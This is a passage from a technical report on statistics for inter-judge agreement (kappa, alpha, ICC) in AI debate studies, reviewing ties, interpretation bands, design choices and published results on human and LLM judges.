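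Scoring a tie as the midpoint between the two sides makes sense if it means they argued equally well. A third category is better if a tie has its own consequence, such as sending a policy back for more research. Treating ties as missing data measures only how often judges name the same winner when they both name one.

The ballot should offer "the sides were equal" and "I can't judge this debate" as separate options, because nobody can separate these answers afterwards if they share one option. A medical study, *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, let assessors call a case "unassessable". It calculated agreement with and without those cases, treating them as missing values for alpha. It called a case an "extreme disagreement" if one assessor found it unassessable and another gave a definite answer. Debate researchers could report how often judges abstain on the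 same debates, alongside their agreement about the winner.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda for AI debate by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham that included "graceful failures", in which a debate could go undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. This was meant to protect judges from obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in them. In the update's experiments, however, the judge had to choose one of two answers.

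An undecided verdict under this rule would fit best as a third category, because it means that the judge read the debate and found both cases inadequate. It would be neither missing data nor a midpoint, which would mean that the two sides were equally persuasive.

### When ties hide a real difference

Judges can also call too many ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested this with pairs of written answers rather than debates. Zhao, Wang and Chen gave language models increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, to stop them from favouring answers that merely looked well sourced. They distinguished three kinds of tie: correct ties between equivalent answers, reasonable ties between answers that people also found hard to separate, and ties that missed a real difference in quality.

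| Type of pair | Pairs that people called tied | Ties by the models under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Slight difference in quality | 96% | 96–100% |
| Moderate difference in quality | 9% | 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33% for DeepSeek V4-Flash |

For slight differences, the models' ties look reasonable because people called ties about as often. For moderate differences, the models called far too many ties. People had also called a tie on only about 12% of the pairs Claude called tied and 15% of those DeepSeek did. These figures come from the second-strictest instructions, which told the models to put correctness first. The strictest instructions, intended as a stress test, reduced GPT-5.5's rate of choosing the better answer by 98 percentage points, to 2%.

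If judges call nearly every debate a tie, treating ties as a third category gives high observed agreement but makes kappa and alpha unstable, for the same reason as when one side wins almost every debate. Treating the ties as missing would discard almost all the data.

The study could identify excessive ties because its authors had weakened one answer in each moderate pair, usually by removing a necessary reasoning step, and two people had checked the results. A debate on a moral question has no such answer key, but a researcher could remove an essential argument from one side's speech and see whether the judges still call a tie. That would test whether they notice a known weakness, but not whether their ties in the original debates were justified.

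### One debate per judge

When each person judges only one debate, as in Liu and colleagues' study, researchers can still use alpha or Fleiss' kappa, or the one-way ICC for graded scores, to estimate how well the panel agrees.

When panels differ in size, it matters how the debates are weighted. Liu and colleagues planned to have 20 people judge each of the four plain debates and five judge each of the 64 debates with a persuasive tactic. Alpha weights debates by their number of verdicts, so the four plain debates would get 20% of the weight in the observed disagreement. If a researcher pooled all the pairs of judges instead, they would get 54%, because 20 people form 190 pairs and five form only 10.

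A nested design can't reveal individual judges' leanings. Suppose half of all potential judges always chose Proposition and the other half always chose Opposition. If a new random panel judged each debate, the verdicts would be indistinguishable from coin tosses, and alpha would be around zero. A crossed design would distinguish these judges from coin-tossers, because each judge would choose the same side in every debate.

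*How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) explains that the same limitation applies to scores. If no judge scores more than one debate, researchers can't separate a judge's general generosity from that judge's reaction to the particular debate or from random error. They therefore can't calculate a consistency ICC, which requires removing differences in generosity. They also can't calculate Cohen's kappa for named judges, because no two judges have more than one debate in common.

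Having each judge see a few debates, with overlapping panels, avoids much of this problem. In an example from ten Hove and colleagues, six research assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos, so that every video receives two ratings. This takes 120 ratings instead of the 360 needed if every assistant rated every video, and the researcher can still estimate how much the raters differ in generosity. In simulations by ten Hove and colleagues with numerical scores, maximum likelihood estimation of a random-effects model worked best with such planned gaps.

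If each person judged even two or three debates, the results would give some information about differences between judges, though not enough to measure any one judge's lean precisely. But one debate may influence how a person judges the next. Randomizing the order would at least prevent the same debates from always coming second.

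## How high does agreement have to be?

Researchers often publish an agreement coefficient with a label such as "substantial" or "acceptable". The usual labels come from a few scales that their inventors offered as rough guides. Using a different coefficient, a different mix of debates or changing a few verdicts can change the label.

### Where the scales come from

Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the labels for kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* to have consistent terms for discussing one medical example. Two neurologists had sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. The published counts give kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly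 arbitrary" but useful for that example. They did not argue that any label marked a kappa high enough for a particular use.

Krippendorff's cutoffs for alpha had a more practical basis. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between two variables tended to be insignificant when researchers had coded them with a reliability below 0.8. Krippendorff allowed tentative conclusions from about 0.67 upwards, and by 2004 considered even 0.8 a low standard.

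ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software manual, summarises Krippendorff's 2019 advice. Researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667, can usually rely on data with an alpha of 0.800 or more, and should require a higher alpha if a mistake could endanger someone's life. The manual also wrongly likens an alpha of 0.500 to tossing a coin. Coin tosses give an alpha of about zero, while an alpha of 0.500 means 75% agreement when judges use two verdicts equally often.

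Many researchers interpret the intraclass correlation (ICC) using the bands in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016). Koo and Li took the bands from a textbook and said that no standard values exist for an acceptable ICC. They told readers to apply the bands to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate. An ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 is therefore "good to excellent", though the estimate alone would be "excellent".

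| Scale | Coefficient | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.667 reject; 0.667–0.800 tentative conclusions only; 0.800 and above usually reliable |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

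### Why one scale can't serve every coefficient

In the earlier example, two judges agreed on 88 Opposition wins and 2 Proposition wins in 100 debates. Their kappa is 0.23, which is "fair", and their one-way ICC is 0.24, which is "poor". Their AC1 is 0.89, which would be "almost perfect" if a researcher applied the kappa labels to it.

Raising the bands for AC1 wouldn't fix this, because the gap between AC1 and kappa grows as the verdicts become more lopsided. An AC1 of 0.80 can occur with a kappa of 0.80 or with a kappa near zero.

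Quadratic-weighted kappa and ICC(2,1) are almost equal in a large study with two judges, but the same value can get a different label depending on which statistic is reported. A value of 0.70 is "substantial" as a kappa but "moderate" as an ICC, and 0.45 is "moderate" as a kappa but "poor" as an ICC.

### What a fixed cutoff demands

The observed agreement (Po) that judges need to reach Krippendorff's cutoffs depends on how their verdicts divide. These values assume a large number of debates.

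| Division of verdicts | Po needed for an alpha of 0.667 | Po needed for an alpha of 0.800 |
|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts, used equally | 83% | 90% |
| Two verdicts, split 90–10 | 94% | 96% |
| Three verdicts, used equally | 78% | 87% |

Uneven prevalence can change the label even when the judging stays the same. For the two judges who each recognised the stronger case 95% of the time, kappa would drop from "almost perfect" to "slight" if Opposition had the stronger case in 99% of debates instead of half. The judges' marginals can also limit kappa. If one judge chooses Proposition in 80% of debates and the other in 30%, kappa can't exceed 0.19, even if both would rank the debates in the same order.

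Kappa also depends on the number of categories and where they are divided. In an earlier example, Judges A and B scored ten debates from 1 to 5 and had a nominal kappa of 0.38. If a researcher merges their scores into three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5), kappa rises to 0.69. With two groups, it is 1.00 if the scores are split between 2 and 3, but 0.58 if they are split between 3 and 4. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas from different studies can be ranked only in broad terms.

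An ICC also depends on whether it describes one judge or a panel's average. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a set of recordings that people rated for emotion, reports an ICC of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average, and calls them "good" and "excellent". Both values should have been labelled "excellent" under the bands it prints, which apply that label from 0.75 upwards and which it wrongly attributes to Koo and Li.

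### Two judges and 60 debates

Suppose two judges agree on 42 of 60 debates and each chooses Proposition half the time. Observed agreement (Po) is 0.70, chance agreement (Pe) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40, at the top of the "fair" band. One more agreement would have raised kappa to 0.43, which is "moderate".

A different sample of 60 debates could easily change kappa by much more than that. If Pe is treated as known, the standard error of kappa is approximately

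√[Po(1 − Po) / N] / (1 − Pe)

where N is the number of debates. Here that is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) / 0.50, or 0.118. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.17 to 0.63, so it runs from "slight" to "substantial". It also assumes that the debates are independent. If several share a motion, the true uncertainty may be greater.

More debates would narrow the interval, but a kappa of exactly 0.40 would still be on the border between two bands. Even with a kappa of 0.50, in the middle of the "moderate" band, it would take about 290 debates for the interval to fit inside the band.

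*Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, proposes a way to account for this uncertainty. The researcher estimates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, then adds the probabilities from the top band down until the total exceeds 95%. The last band added is the label. For the 60 debates, kappa has about a 50% chance of being at least "moderate" and just over a 95% chance of being at least "fair", so the label is "fair". In Gwet's simulations, the ordinary method of looking up the band that contains the estimate could label purely random ratings "excellent" when the study was small.

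A higher cutoff also requires a larger sample. For two coders and four equally common codes, ATLAS.ti gives a minimum of 81 codings to test for an alpha of 0.667 and 139 for 0.800, both at the 5% significance level. These minimums rise when some codes are used more often than others.

### A pass at 0.72 and a fail at 0.65

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a cutoff can matter. In this evaluation, pairs of experts judged how AI models answered questions about the news. The experts first decided whether each response was politically neutral, then labeled the political lean of those that weren't as left, right, or none/other. Goldfarb and colleagues set a minimum alpha of 0.67, citing Krippendorff.

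| Judgment | Validation set | Test set | 95% interval for test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Political lean | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

On the test set, neutrality passed and lean narrowly failed, though lean had passed on the validation set. The cutoff of 0.67 lies inside both test-set intervals, so either true alpha could be above or below it.

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends reporting the probability that the true alpha is below the required minimum. This probability is estimated by bootstrapping, which means recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data. In the paper's example, five observers who rated newspaper coverage of a political candidate had an alpha of 0.76. The probability of falling short was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and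 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

The chance that the true alpha is below the 0.67 cutoff is about 20% for neutrality and 60% for lean. Goldfarb and colleagues don't report these probabilities, which are rough calculations from the widths of their intervals. About four more disagreements among roughly 160 responses would have lowered alpha for neutrality to the cutoff, while one or two fewer among about 100 would have raised alpha for lean to it.

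Goldfarb and colleagues say that lean is harder to agree on because it has three categories. That may be true of the raw percentage, but alpha already corrects for the lower agreement expected by chance. If the experts used all the labels equally, they would need less raw agreement to reach 0.67 with three labels than with two. A better explanation might be that a slight lean is hard to distinguish from "none/other", which the experts' individual labels could confirm.

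When agreement falls below the cutoff, Goldfarb and colleagues revise their instructions, which is a sensible use of a low alpha. But if researchers keep revising and retesting until they pass, some will pass by luck, so they should confirm the final result on new responses.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A researcher can ask whether a model judge agrees with people as much as people agree with each other, instead of using a fixed cutoff. If everyone judges the same cases with the same categories, having most cases fall into one category will usually lower both chance-corrected agreement scores.

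*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with three trained annotators, who each scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues kept the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, then calculated each model's average kappa with the annotators. They called a model "human-like" if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

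This method still needs an arbitrary cutoff. With a limit of half a standard deviation, 12 models would have been human-like and 6 super-consistent, while a limit of one and a half standard deviations would have made 29 human-like and none super-consistent. The standard deviation is itself uncertain because it comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators.

The human baseline also seems to have varied, because Han and colleagues calculated a separate human average for each model's comparison. A model with a kappa of 0.780 was almost exactly average. If the average had been 0.801 for every model, with the same spread, about half of the models classed as human-like would not have qualified. The highest kappa for any super-consistent model was 0.813. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might be more reliable than people or might be oversimplifying.

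The human figure of 0.801 is not a suitable target for moral debates because the annotators had reference answers, studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could continue. Judges of a moral motion have no reference answer, so a suitable comparison is the agreement among people who judged the same debates under the same instructions.

Even then, the level of agreement between people may be too easy to match. In the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, annotators ranked answers by how manipulative they were, and alpha was near zero, so a model that chose at random would have agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. When human agreement is low, a researcher needs to know why before using it as a standard.

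### Careless judges or different values?

Suppose half of all judges put people's welfare first and half put individual rights first. The two principles favour the same side in 20% of debates and opposite sides in the rest, and every judge applies their principle without error. Two judges with the same principle always agree, while two with different principles agree in only 20% of debates. A randomly chosen pair therefore agrees 60% of the time. If each side receives half the votes, kappa is 0.20, which is labelled "slight" agreement.

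Careless judges could produce the same kappa. If all the judges shared one principle but each independently misapplied it in about 28% of debates, any two of them would also agree 60% of the time.

A researcher could tell these panels apart by having the judges decide the same debates again. The judges with different principles would repeat all their verdicts, but the careless ones would repeat only 60% of theirs if their mistakes were random each time. Asking judges about their principles beforehand would also help, because in the first panel kappa would be 1 among judges who share the same principles. Real judges will often both differ in their principles and make careless mistakes. Someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions would also repeat the same verdicts.

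Goldfarb and colleagues allow for "reasonable pluralism", their term for deep disagreement among competent experts. They refer such cases to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. This produces a single label for training an AI judge, but they acknowledge that it can hide meaningful ambiguity, which they plan to record in future. In a moral debate, a 6–4 vote may reflect the mix of judges on the panel more than which side argued better.

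Whether disagreement is random or follows a pattern also matters if researchers use the verdicts to train a model. Krippendorff's argument for 0.8 assumed that disagreements were random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when they aren't. They simulated data with known correct labels, added coding errors and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network could learn the real pattern even from labels with a low kappa. When coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy could then be higher than its true accuracy, because the test labels contained the same errors. In some simulations this happened even with a kappa above 0.8.

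A panel of judges who all put welfare first could therefore pass any of these cutoffs, and their verdicts could be used to train a model to judge the same way. If the test verdicts came from similar judges, the model would score well, and the results would not show that judges who put rights first would have decided many of the debates differently.

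## If judges agree more after a debate, what does that show?

Suppose two judges decide 100 motions twice, first after reading only the motions and then after reading a debate on each. Each judge chooses Opposition on half the motions before reading the debates and on 90% afterwards.

| | Both Opposition | Judges split | Both Proposition | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debates | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
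| After the debates | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

Raw agreement rises by 12 percentage points while kappa falls to zero. PABAK rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and AC1 from 0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher who chose the coefficient after seeing the results could report either a large improvement or a drop to chance-level agreement.

After the debates, a second judge would overturn 18% of verdicts instead of 30%. But Judge A's verdict no longer helps to predict Judge B's. Before the debates, Judge B chose Proposition in 70% of the motions that Judge A gave to Proposition and in 30% of the rest. Afterwards, Judge B chose Proposition in 10% of both groups. The verdicts after the debates are split exactly like those of the earlier pair who ignored the arguments, so we can't tell from the table whether the debates convinced both judges or brought out a shared tendency to favor one side.

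### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two debate protocols should use the same motions for both, because a more one-sided set can lower kappa by itself. Doctors face the same problem when they compare studies of how reliably surgeons classify shoulder fractures. In *Surgeons agree more on treatment recommendations than on classification*, about 30% of fractures were non-displaced, compared with 85% in a classic 1970 study.

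Even with the same motions, the marginals can shift, because a debate can change how often judges choose each side. That shift is a finding, so researchers should report it alongside Po and kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

The same people or models should judge under each protocol, or the researcher should assign judges to protocols at random. People who judge a motion twice may stick to their first verdict. Random assignment avoids this problem but requires more judges.

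The two protocols must also use the same coding and the same number of possible verdicts. Consultancy has no second speaker, so a researcher comparing it with debate has to code verdicts by the answer chosen. If only one protocol allows ties, the same rate of agreement can give different kappas.

Even a fair comparison needs a margin of error. For the 100 motions above, the 95% interval for the fall in kappa runs from about 0.13 to 0.67 if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. Since both sets cover the same motions, it would be better to resample whole motions and recalculate both kappas each time.

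### Human and model judges on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people and language models judged 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. The human judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the pandemic, could ask questions during three rounds before answering "true" or "false". The researchers then repeated each session with a model judge.

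The kappas in this table were calculated from the published agreement rates, assuming that both kinds of judge answered "true" half the time.

| Model judge | Agreement with people, debate | Agreement with people, consultancy | Kappa, debate | Kappa, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 67.9% | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Given the person's background and beliefs | 66.1% | 64.7% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

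Rahman and colleagues balanced the numbers of true and false claims, but they don't report how often the judges answered "true". Even if exactly half the claims were true, the published accuracy and agreement figures for debate without a persona would be consistent with any kappa from about 0 to 0.42.

Coding the verdicts as right or wrong avoids this problem. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed in 58% of sessions. They actually agreed in 67.9%, which gives a kappa of about 0.24, again calculated from the published figures. Both were right in about 54% of sessions and both wrong in 14%, so roughly one agreement in five was on the wrong answer. For consultancy, the same calculation gives only a range for kappa, from −0.04 to 0.04, because the published results place GPT-4o's accuracy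 only between about 51% and 70%.

The model without a persona agreed with people more under debate than under consultancy, but the protocol may not be the only reason. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of their 68 consultancy judges for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their accuracy was 63.2% before the debates, compared with 61.4% before consultancy, so they were not much better informed. But people who reason carefully about arguments may be easier for a model to match. The model judges also asked their own questions, so a person and a model could read different arguments about the same claim.

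Giving the model a persona nearly eliminated the difference between protocols. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate captures human judgment patterns without personalisation, whereas consultancy needs it. Deference to the consultant could also explain part of the change. People sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions (calculated from the published counts). If a persona made the model side with the consultant equally often, and the model and the person heard the same side, they would agree in 61% of sessions even if their decisions were independent.

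Debate can also improve accuracy without producing much agreement. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues compared whether separate judges who shared only the debate transcript reached the right answer, and found an intraclass correlation of at most 0.04. If judges are right 58% of the time, they would then agree in at most 53% of cases, compared with 51% by chance.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

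Reversing the answer key would make every right verdict wrong but leave kappa, alpha and the ICC unchanged. None of these coefficients can show whether judges agree on the right answer or the wrong one.

Researchers can measure shared errors when they have trusted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Alpha was 0.55, and the models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent errors would have produced a rate of about 0.02%.

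Kohli summarises this with an effective number of judges,

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.391, the result is 2.2. This means that the panel's average error rate is about as uncertain as that of two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/ρ, or 2.6.

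Even independent judges would share some errors, because some items are hard for everyone. But difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explains little of the 0.391. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

Asking the models to reason step by step increased the error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Debate also gives judges more reasoning to consider, and this result shows that extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent.

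Using models from different companies may not help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers with known preferences. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since each one marks all the accurate judges wrong at once.

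Judges that are copies of one model, like those in the six-model jury, are obviously not independent, and small differences in training may not make them so. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The average correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel.

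Dependent judges can also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was significant when the test counted every vote separately but not when it counted each item once. A study that compares debate protocols should likewise count debates rather than individual votes.

Moral debates have no agreed answers, so a researcher can't identify the judges' errors or measure how they correlate. A researcher could include some factual motions with known answers and estimate the judges' shared errors on those, but Hossain and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to substantially different tasks.

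### When models agree with each other but not with people

Models' verdicts can also be compared with people's, though people's verdicts on moral questions aren't necessarily correct. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three people who had scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of judges.

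| Quality scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

For linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but models agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which had requirements that judges could check. The gap also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

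Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that averaging more models closes most of the gap on the two subjective qualities, although they argue that it can't close the gap. For linguistic acceptability, one model had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, compared with 0.38 for the average of five models and 0.43 for a third person (calculated from the published angles between sets of scores). Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models gives about 0.40. It therefore took a panel of models to come nearly as close to other people's scores as one person did.

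Models can also agree because they all overlook the same thing. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models praised a pitch for a private tutoring business in China without noticing that a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus 9.3. When instructed to recall relevant knowledge first, Gemini still gave 9.9, but Claude gave 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. The models agreed less because two of them had noticed a serious flaw.

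Song and colleagues also tested how much the models' agreement depends on sharing a scoring guide, or rubric. When each model wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. Giving the models the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of the rubric accounts for about 62% of the agreement and regard much of that agreement as artificial. But shared headings may just ensure that judges assess the same qualities, and because the study had no human scores, it can't show which rubrics gave more accurate results.

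A debate could have a similar effect. If both sides argue about the cost of a policy, the judges may all base their decisions on cost and agree more often than they did before. Their agreement would then depend on the debaters' choice of topic, and a debate about fairness might produce equally strong agreement for the other side.

### Clearer instructions, more consensus

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether researchers could improve a rubric using only the disagreements between judges. Five judge models scored a sample of items on each part of a rubric. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric. The experiment used 129,770 requests to the judges and compared their scores with existing human ratings on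 three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the random-clause control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Everyday conversations | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each benchmark, so its rows aren't comparable. For news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect on alpha, so the gain came from choosing disputed clauses to rewrite. But the judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change. The interval for that change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so agreement with experts could have risen slightly or fallen by a little more.

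Agreement with experts was 0.022 higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, although the interval just included zero. If a clause has two reasonable meanings, an editor without human scores can't know which one the experts had in mind. Clarifying the clause may therefore lead all the judges to adopt the wrong meaning.

None of the changes on the other two benchmarks met the study's criteria for an effect. In the medical conversations, the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the items, which left little room for improvement. In the everyday conversations, alpha rose by less than 0.05, the minimum increase the researchers had decided in advance to count. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so those judges may have found it especially easy to interpret the targeted edits the same way.

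### Why researchers still need agreement

Low agreement limits how accurate judges can be. When two judges disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + Po)/2. Judges who agree on 60% of cases can average at most 80% accuracy. High agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, since judges who agree on 90% of cases could have an average accuracy anywhere from 5% to 95%.

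Low agreement is also a problem when there is no answer key. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public services, points out that results then depend on an arbitrary choice of judge. It had three judge models score 200 outputs on each of several measures. Alpha was 0.42 on noise sensitivity, the least reliable measure. The measures' rank correlations were nearly the same as their alphas, so differences in the judges' strictness could not explain the low values. If a debate study had judges like these, replacing one could change which protocol appeared to work better.

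To test whether a particular debate produced the agreement, researchers can run several debates on each motion, then have some pairs of judges read the same debate and other pairs read different ones. If both kinds of pairs agreed equally often, the agreement would probably come from the motion or from what the judges already believed. If judges agreed more when they read the same debate, something in that debate must have influenced them, though it could as easily be one side's confident style as its arguments.

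## Which statistic suits which judging design?

The choice of statistic depends mainly on whether judges name a winner or give a score, and on whether the same judges see every debate. This table gives a default for each of nine common designs.

| Judging design | Main statistic | Report beside it | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed judges, winner verdicts | Cohen's kappa | The four cell counts | Adding correlations that repeat one number |
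| Complete panel, winner verdicts | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha | Raw agreement, vote splits, each judge's marginals | Reporting only how often the panel was unanimous |
| Panel with gaps | Alpha | Missing verdicts by judge and by motion | Deleting every incomplete debate |
| One debate per judge, several judges per debate | Alpha, or the one-way ICC for scores | Number of judges per debate and how they were assigned | Treating a spreadsheet column as one judge |
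| 1-to-5 scores | Weighted kappa for two judges, ordinal or interval alpha for a panel | The distribution of scores | Leaving out the weights |
| Numerical scores averaged over a panel | Agreement ICC for the average, ICC(2,k) | Single-judge ICC and variance components | Quoting the panel's reliability as if it were one judge's |
| Winner with confidence | Interval alpha on signed scores | Kappa or alpha for the winner alone | Forgetting that confidence starts at 50% |
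| Model judge checked against humans | Kappa between the model and each person | Kappa between people, and the direction of disagreements | Reducing people's verdicts to one "correct" label |
| One judge repeated with sides swapped | Share of motions on which the same side wins twice | The same share for unchanged reruns | Presenting it as agreement between judges |

### Designs in which judges name a winner

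Cohen's kappa suits two named judges whose separate habits are part of the comparison, and the only other figures to report with it are the four cell counts. Researchers often report correlations instead of those counts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and explain that with only two possible verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are the same number, so reporting several is no better than reporting one. Ranking two values only relabels them, so a rank correlation can't differ from an ordinary one. Phi and Spearman's correlation would therefore satisfy Geijer and colleagues' advice to report two or more indicators that point in the same direction, whatever the win-or-lose verdicts were.

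Kappa and phi differ only in their denominators. If the cells are a, b, c and d, read row by row, both have ad − bc on top. Kappa divides it by the ordinary average of (a + b)(b + d) and (a + c)(c + d), and phi divides it by their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. The two are equal only when the judges have the same marginals or when both statistics are zero, so a gap between them is a sign that the judges choose Proposition at different rates. For the earlier judges who chose Proposition in 80% and 30% of debates, phi is 0.33 and kappa is 0.19.

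For a complete panel, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend choosing one coefficient, since Fleiss' kappa and alpha are nearly equal. Their checklist also treats the average pairwise phi as equivalent, but that holds only when the judges' marginals match. For the pair with a phi of 0.33, alpha is about zero. The judges should also be interchangeable for the study's purposes. If one judge is a leading model and the other four are small ones, a single coefficient is hard to interpret, so the researcher should publish the pairwise kappas too.

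Alpha is the default when some verdicts are missing because it uses all the verdicts on any debate that at least two judges rated. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used it on ratings from ten physicians, some of which were missing, and also reported raw agreement, kappa and PABAK.

When each person judges only one debate, a spreadsheet may still have columns called "Judge 1" and "Judge 2", with a different person in every row of each column. Software will still calculate Cohen's kappa from these columns, but the result depends on who happened to be entered first in each row. For the judges who chose Proposition 80% and 30% of the time, shuffling the two verdicts within each row would lower Cohen's kappa from 0.19 to about −0.01 but leave alpha unchanged.

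### Designs with scores or confidence

A weighted kappa or a graded alpha gives credit for near misses, so researchers have to report how much credit it gives. The distribution of scores matters just as much. In a study by Piccioli and colleagues, two tax-law experts had negative kappas on ratings where nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. The experts also counted the citations and reasons in the same judgments. Those counts varied widely, and their linearly weighted kappa was 0.91. The low kappas for the other ratings therefore don't show that the experts were careless in general.

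For averaged scores, Geijer and colleagues give four questions that determine the form of the ICC: whether the same judges score every debate, whether those judges represent a wider population, whether the study will use one judge's score or the average, and whether it needs agreement or only consistency. ICC(2,k) applies when the answer to the first two is yes and the study needs agreement on the average score. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives the consistency form for both a single rating and the mean of three, so readers won't mistake one for the other.

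For a winner with a confidence level, a separate kappa for the winner shows disagreements that the signed score can hide.

### Checking one judge

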